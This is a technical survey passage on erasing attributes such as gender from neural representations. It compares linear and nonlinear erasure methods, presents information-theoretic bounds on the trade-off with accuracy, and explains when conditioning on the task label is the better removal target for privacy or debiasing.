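Linear scores can still be useful after such an edit. The rule "woman if z is above 0.5" is right about every man and half the women, or 75% overall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about the AUC, which measures only ranking. Suppose two-thirds of women are at −1, a third are at +2 and all men are at 0. Both groups average 0, but −z ranks a woman above a man two-thirds of the time.

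### Moving points to the decision boundary

In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) measured how much gender information remains in word vectors after linear removal. They trained linear and nonlinear support vector machines to predict from the edited vectors whether a word was labelled male-biased or female-biased. INLP repeatedly deletes the direction that a linear classifier uses, RLACE trains against a linear adversary, and KCE is a version of RLACE that first transforms the features nonlinearly. IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection) is their own method. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

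| Method | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 |
| RLACE | 53.8 | 92.5 |
| KCE | 60.0 | 96.2 |
| IGBP | 56.6 | 69.9 |

IGBP trains a nonlinear classifier to predict the attribute from frozen representations. Write $f(z)$ for its logit, which is zero where the classifier is undecided. Each representation then moves by

$$z' = z - \frac{f(z)}{\|\nabla f(z)\|^2}\,\nabla f(z)$$

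If the classifier is linear near z, this step ends exactly on its decision boundary, where it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The method then trains a new classifier on the moved points and repeats. When the classifiers are linear throughout, IGBP is the same as INLP.

Iskander and colleagues contrast this with the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes the most revealing points only weakly. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 2 and a woman is at z = 1.5. Her logit is 3, so the classifier gives "woman" a probability of 0.953. One gradient-reversal step of size 1 moves her to about 1.41, and further steps against the same classifier would eventually carry her past zero to the men's side. IGBP moves her to zero in one step and leaves her there.

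It can also solve the example with women at −1 and +1, if the men are spread narrowly and evenly around 0. Let the classifier's logit be $c(|z|-0.5)$, which a network with one hidden layer can compute. Women at +1 move to +0.5 and women at −1 to −0.5. Men just above zero also move to +0.5, and men just below it to −0.5. Both genders are then split evenly between the same two points, so Z contains no information about gender.

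On real data, the removal was incomplete. A nonlinear classifier identified gender in the biographies 99.3% of the time from the original features, 95.8% after INLP and 69.7% after IGBP. IGBP did much better than the linear methods, and accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. But 69.7% is still well above the roughly 54% expected from always answering "man". IGBP also makes the model slower to use, because every new input has to pass through all the saved classifiers in turn.

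### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which tries to match the groups' whole distributions instead of just their averages, still described the problem as largely open. The difficulty is to remove one attribute and keep the rest, since removing everything is easy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the extreme case, a function that outputs random representations. Earlier general methods could not guarantee that the attribute was removed or that the other information was kept.

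Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the adversary with a measure of dependence called HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. HSIC sums the squared covariances between many smooth functions of Z and many smooth functions of the attribute. With suitable families of functions, it is zero only if Z and the attribute are independent. In the example with z at −1, 0 and +1, functions close to z² would make it positive. HSIC has a closed-form estimate, so there is no second network to retrain as the encoder changes.

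Obliviator alternates between training a small encoder to lower this dependence and rearranging its output so that the useful information is easier to keep. In all the main experiments, the later classifiers' accuracy fell close to that of a constant guess. With the best earlier methods, it stayed 8 to 14 points above that level. The last part of the removal was the slowest. With one language model, lowering the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to the level of a constant guess took 324 seconds.

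It also lowered profession accuracy a lot. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared Obliviator with its own method on the biographies. When gender accuracy was about 56%, which is close to a constant guess, profession accuracy was about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator used the profession labels during removal. It was about 74% with the paper's method, which did not use those labels.

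They train an encoder to produce Z from the original features and a decoder to reconstruct those features from Z and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, Z does not need to carry it. A second term in the loss lowers the HSIC between Z and the attribute. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of the attribute, they prove that

$$I(X;Z) = H(X|S)$$

where $X$ is the original features. No representation that is independent of the attribute can retain more information about $X$.

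The theorem assumes that the rest of the information in $X$ is independent of the attribute. It also assumes the independence of $Z$, so it cannot show that a trained encoder has achieved it. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure might not meet these conditions. In practice, the evidence for removal is again the accuracy of later classifiers, and this evidence varies with the language model. With features from LLaMA, their method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender was still predictable about 63% of the time at that setting.

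*LEACE* conjectured that no tractable method could hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless someone knew in detail how the data were generated. The newer methods do considerably less damage, but their representations have been tested against only a few kinds of classifier, so they have not refuted the conjecture.

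## Whether full removal is the right goal when attribute and task are linked

Even an adversary that keeps up with the encoder and can detect any pattern is useful only if the encoder is trained for the right objective. Researchers remove attributes for two reasons, which the literature often merges. The first is privacy, where nobody should be able to recover the attribute from Z. The other is debiasing, where the task prediction should not depend on the attribute, regardless of what else Z contains.

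### Networks that carry an attribute without using it

Suppose Z holds two numbers, one for hair colour and one for gender, and the task classifier gives the gender number a weight of zero. Its predictions do not use that number, but anyone with access to Z can read it.

Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2021), in *Bridging the gap between debiasing and privacy for deep learning*, asked whether debiasing methods also protect privacy. They applied four of them to digits whose background colour matched the digit in 99% to 99.9% of training images, then trained a linear classifier to read the colour from the frozen features. All four methods improved digit recognition on images with random colours. But the colour was easier to read after RUBi, which reweights the network's outputs during training, than with no debiasing.

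Their own method, EnD, did best on both measures. It pushes apart the features of images that share the attribute. They also tried it on photographs and chest X-rays, with gender as the attribute. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Task accuracy, no debiasing | Task accuracy, EnD | Gender accuracy, no debiasing | Gender accuracy, EnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 70.3 | 91.2 | 59.2 | 50.0 |
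| Makeup | 62.0 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 63.9 |
| Age (trained on young women, older men) | 77.2 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 50.0 |
| Age (trained on older women, young men) | 62.0 | 78.8 | 63.7 | 50.1 |
| Pneumonia | 78.1 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 55.3 |

Barbano and colleagues conclude that a debiasing method protects privacy if it hides the attribute instead of reweighting it. But a linear attacker is a weak test of whether the attribute is hidden, and gender still leaked through makeup, as it did with IRENE.

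Leakage is also poor evidence of bias. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) trained networks on CelebA with varying numbers of images that broke the link between task and attribute. A linear classifier predicted the attribute from the most biased network's features with an AUC of 0.982. The AUC was 0.972 for a network trained on balanced data, although that network did much better on its worst-performing group.

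In language models, too, bias can fall while the attribute stays readable. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) switched off internal features that contributed to racial bias about professions. Measured bias fell by 23.1%, while the model's accuracy at recognising race from names fell only from 94.9% to 94.3%.

### The price of independence

Suppose a set of photographs shows 100 women and 100 men, and 90 of the women and 10 of the men are blond.

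| | Blond | Not blond |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 90 |

Hair colour and gender then share $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. A representation that predicts hair colour perfectly must contain those bits, so a classifier can predict gender from it with 90% accuracy. A representation Z that is independent of gender therefore can't predict hair colour perfectly.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) give a lower bound on this loss in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a classifier gives a positive answer equally often in both groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the proportions that are actually positive. For example, if 90% of women and 10% of men are blond, a classifier that calls a share $r$ of each group blond must be wrong about at least $0.9 - r$ of the women and $r - 0.1$ of the men. These add up to 0.8 for any $r$. If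 the groups are the same size, the average error is therefore at least 40%, and accuracy is at most 60%.

An encoder could reach that limit with three codes:

- **Code A:** the 10 blond men and 10 of the blond women.
- **Code B:** the 10 women who are not blond and 10 of the men who are not.
- **Code C:** the remaining 80 blond women and 80 men who are not blond.

Each code contains equal numbers of women and men, so Z is independent of gender. Codes A and B determine hair colour for 40 people. For the other 160, the classifier's predictions are no better than chance and about half are right, so it classifies about 120 of the 200 people correctly.

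The encoder minimises $H(Y|Z) - \lambda H(S|Z)$, and Xie and colleagues call this conflict between the two terms a competing equilibrium. The weight $\lambda$ determines which term takes priority. In the example, a Z that contains only hair colour scores $-0.469\lambda$ bits. The three codes score $0.8 - \lambda$, which is the lowest possible score for a representation independent of gender. When $\lambda$ is below about 1.5, the hair-colour score is lower, so the optimal encoder leaks gender even against a best-response adversary. Xie and colleagues used a weight of 1 in their fairness experiments.

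Removing the attribute can still help people who don't fit its correlation with the task. On the Adult dataset, Xie and colleagues raised accuracy from 74.8% to 78.8% for the groups that were in the minority within their income class.

### A bound for partial removal

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a limit that also covers encoders that remove only part of the attribute:

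$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;S) + H(Y|S)$$

The left side measures how much Z reveals about the task label, which limits how well any classifier can predict the label from Z. $H(Y|S)$ is zero when the attribute determines the label and grows as the link between them weakens, so a lower value means a stronger bias.

$Z$ contains no more information about $Y$ alone than about $Y$ and $S$ together, and the chain rule splits the joint information into $I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S)$. The last term is at most $H(Y|S)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. Therefore $I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;S) + H(Y|S)$.

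In the hair example, the bound allows up to 0.469 bits of information about hair colour after gender information is removed. The true maximum is 0.2 bits, the amount in the three codes, so the bound can be loose.

Li and colleagues then tested existing methods, including that of Kim and colleagues, under stronger bias than in earlier studies. With coloured digits, they reduced the variation in each digit's colour below the usual range. Each method had a breaking point beyond which it did no better than a network without debiasing. The same happened with hair colour in CelebA and income in Adult as they removed examples that contradicted the link with gender.

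The table shows the extreme case, in which the training data contained no such examples. Accuracy is measured in percent on test data where label and gender are unrelated. Information is estimated in nats with MINE on the training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no debiasing | Accuracy, six methods | I(Z;S), no debiasing | I(Z;S), six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 66.1 | 63.2–66.8 | 0.57 | 0.55–0.57 |
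| Adult | 50.6 | 50.1–50.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In this case, label and gender are the same variable, so a loss that depends only on the labels cannot distinguish the one to remove from the one to keep. The bound then implies that any accuracy above guessing on the training data comes with leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that the methods kept accuracy because their objectives give it more weight than removal. They took the settings from the original papers, so a larger weight on removal might have changed the leakage figures.

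The bound applies to one distribution at a time, so it does not directly explain the poor accuracy on the test data. A representation that contains only hair colour would allow perfect accuracy on both the training and test sets. It would share 0.531 bits with gender in the example above and none in a set where the two are unrelated. This representation is ideal for debiasing, but every target that requires independence penalises it during training.

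### Removing only what the task label does not explain

*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes that the representation may carry information about the attribute only as far as the true task label does, so that $I(Z;S|Y) = 0$. The argument concerns a link that exists in the training data but not where people will use the classifier, such as a collection of pet photographs in which most dogs happen to have light fur. A perfect classifier violates full independence on that collection, because its answers match the species, which is correlated with fur colour. But it meets the conditional criterion, because among the dogs its answer is always "dog", whatever their fur colour. Reimers and colleagues give a proof for linear data.

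Four representations from the hair example show how the two criteria differ. Information is in bits.

| What Z contains | I(Z;S) | I(Z;S given Y) | Best accuracy on hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour and gender | 1 | 0.469 | 100% |
| Hair colour only | 0.531 | 0 | 100% |
| The three codes | 0 | 0.269 | 60% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The three codes are independent of gender, but they reveal it to anyone who knows the person's hair colour. In code C, every blond person is a woman and everyone else is a man. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when a binary label and a binary attribute are linked, a representation that is independent of the attribute but still contains information about the label must reveal the attribute among people with the same label.

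To use the conditional criterion, engineers give the adversary the true task label as an extra input during training. Its lowest possible loss becomes $H(S|Z,Y)$, and

$$I(Z;S|Y) = H(S|Y) - \min_{\theta_a} L_{adv}$$

Each target then changes:

- **Raised cross-entropy:** The encoder's update is the same as before, but the ceiling on the loss falls from $H(S)$ to $H(S|Y)$, here from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. If Z contains only hair colour, it adds nothing to what the adversary already has, so the encoder has no more gender information to remove.
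- **Uniform and entropy targets:** An adversary that knows a person is blond should answer "woman" with probability 0.9, even if Z is empty. As with any unequal classes, engineers can reweight the data or aim for the class frequencies, here separately for each label.
- **Mutual information:** IRENE's score needs a separate table for each label, averaged over labels. MINE and CLUB must shuffle attributes only among photographs with the same label.

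### Accuracy under the conditional criterion

Reimers and colleagues first used tiny images of crosses and squares. In training, every cross was green and every square violet, but the test colours were random. They compared three measures of dependence, each with and without the task label. Two are kernel estimates, one of mutual information and the other of HSIC. The third uses neural networks to search for the strongest correlation between a function of Z and a function of the attribute. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 runs.

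| Measure | Recognise shape, without label | Recognise shape, with label | Recognise colour, without label | Recognise colour, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| HSIC | 74.4 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 86.8 |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

Without debiasing, accuracy was 81.9% for shape and 79.1% for colour. All the conditional versions beat those figures, and most of the unconditional ones made the network less accurate.

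The size of the gains is a little puzzling, because all the crosses were green. A two-valued colour label would therefore give $I(Z;S|Y) = 0$ for every encoder, and the penalty would do nothing. The attribute was the image's average colour, so the penalty must have acted on small colour differences among images of the same shape. Tuning may also have contributed to the lead over earlier methods, because Reimers and colleagues tuned their own settings on unbiased images but took the competitors' settings from the original papers. One competitor already penalised how well an adversary could predict the attribute from the representation and the label together. It scored 74.7% and 75.0%, below the network without debiasing, so giving an adversary the label is not enough.

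On real photographs of cats and dogs, the gains were smaller. These are the results with HSIC, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dogs with dark fur (and cats with light fur) in training | No debiasing | HSIC without label | HSIC with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 50% (no bias) | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

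Requiring independence lowered performance by up to four points. The conditional version mostly avoids this loss and improves on ordinary training by at most about two points. It does not help when fur colour and species coincide completely.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical of removal. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, they prove that if test data resemble training data, removing attribute information that an ordinary network would have kept lowers accuracy. The proof assumes that an ordinary network keeps only information that helps with its task. Real networks often keep more, as the AUC of 0.972 after balanced training shows, so the result has little bearing on privacy. In the pneumonia experiment, EnD hid most of the gender information with almost no loss of performance.

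Their experiments support the pessimism about accuracy. They applied Kim and colleagues' method to five sets of medical images, with eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When test and training data matched, removal did not appreciably improve accuracy for either group in any combination. They then biased the training data against one group by taking half of its images of disease and either blurring them, deleting them or labelling them healthy, and tested on unbiased data. Removal helped that group mainly when the images were blurred and the attribute was easy to predict from them. When the attribute was hard to predict, removal reduced accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues found the same trends with a method that conditions on the task label.

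### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* provides the clearest recent comparison, using 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The paper compared LEACE with a version that removes only the tube information within each diagnosis. Results are given as AUCs.

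| What the classifier predicts | No removal | LEACE | Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker using only the representation scores lower than that, so a standard check would find no leak beyond the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube is still detectable with an AUC of 0.771. The conditional version of LEACE leaks about as much among these patients and recovers three-quarters of what the linear classifier lost. Neither version stops nonlinear attackers. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, the conditional version preserved accuracy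 only where the two attributes were strongly linked.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) tries to avoid the trade-off by removing the attribute linearly while preserving the representation's covariance with the task label. On the X-rays, however, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* found that linear classifiers retrained after this method scored within 0.009 of those retrained after LEACE.

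Nonlinear removal does similar damage, but the damage can be confined to features linked to the attribute. In artificial data with three hidden features, Simai and colleagues made one depend more and more on the attribute. That feature gradually became harder to recover, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable and leakage stayed at chance.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports results for gradient reversal at different strengths. At a strength of 25, the AUC for the attribute was 0.542, close to chance. At a strength of 0.7, task AUC fell only from 0.834 to 0.805. Because the strengths differ, these results do not show that the model achieved both at once.

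### Matching the target to the goal

If the people who receive Z must learn nothing about the attribute, full independence is the right aim, even though it reduces accuracy. Maximising the cross-entropy of a thoroughly retrained adversary suits this goal, as does minimising a mutual-information estimate, because both relate directly to how much leaks. The uniform and entropy targets are more useful when few photographs have attribute labels, provided that the classes are balanced or reweighted. If full independence would reduce accuracy too much, engineers can choose the information they need to keep and minimise the leak subject to that constraint, which *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls relaxed erasure.

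If a hospital instead releases the diagnosis along with Z, recipients can infer the presence of a tube from the diagnosis, whatever the encoder does. The hospital should therefore limit what Z reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already does, which is the conditional criterion.

The conditional criterion also suits debiasing when the link between attribute and task is an artefact of the training data. Maximising cross-entropy and minimising mutual information are the easiest methods to adapt to it. The uniform target suits it least, because the attribute's classes are usually unequal in size within each task label. But debiasing doesn't require removing the attribute if the task classifier can learn to ignore it, as the network trained on balanced data largely did.

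Neither criterion settles what to do when the attribute really affects the outcome. In an example from Reimers and colleagues, a system that predicts absence from work should ignore pregnancy, even though sex affects absence in real use as well as in the training data. Their argument for conditioning on the label does not apply here, because an accurate label would carry the effect of pregnancy into the predictions. If an employer wants equal predictions for women and men, it must accept the loss of accuracy that Zhao and Gordon calculate.
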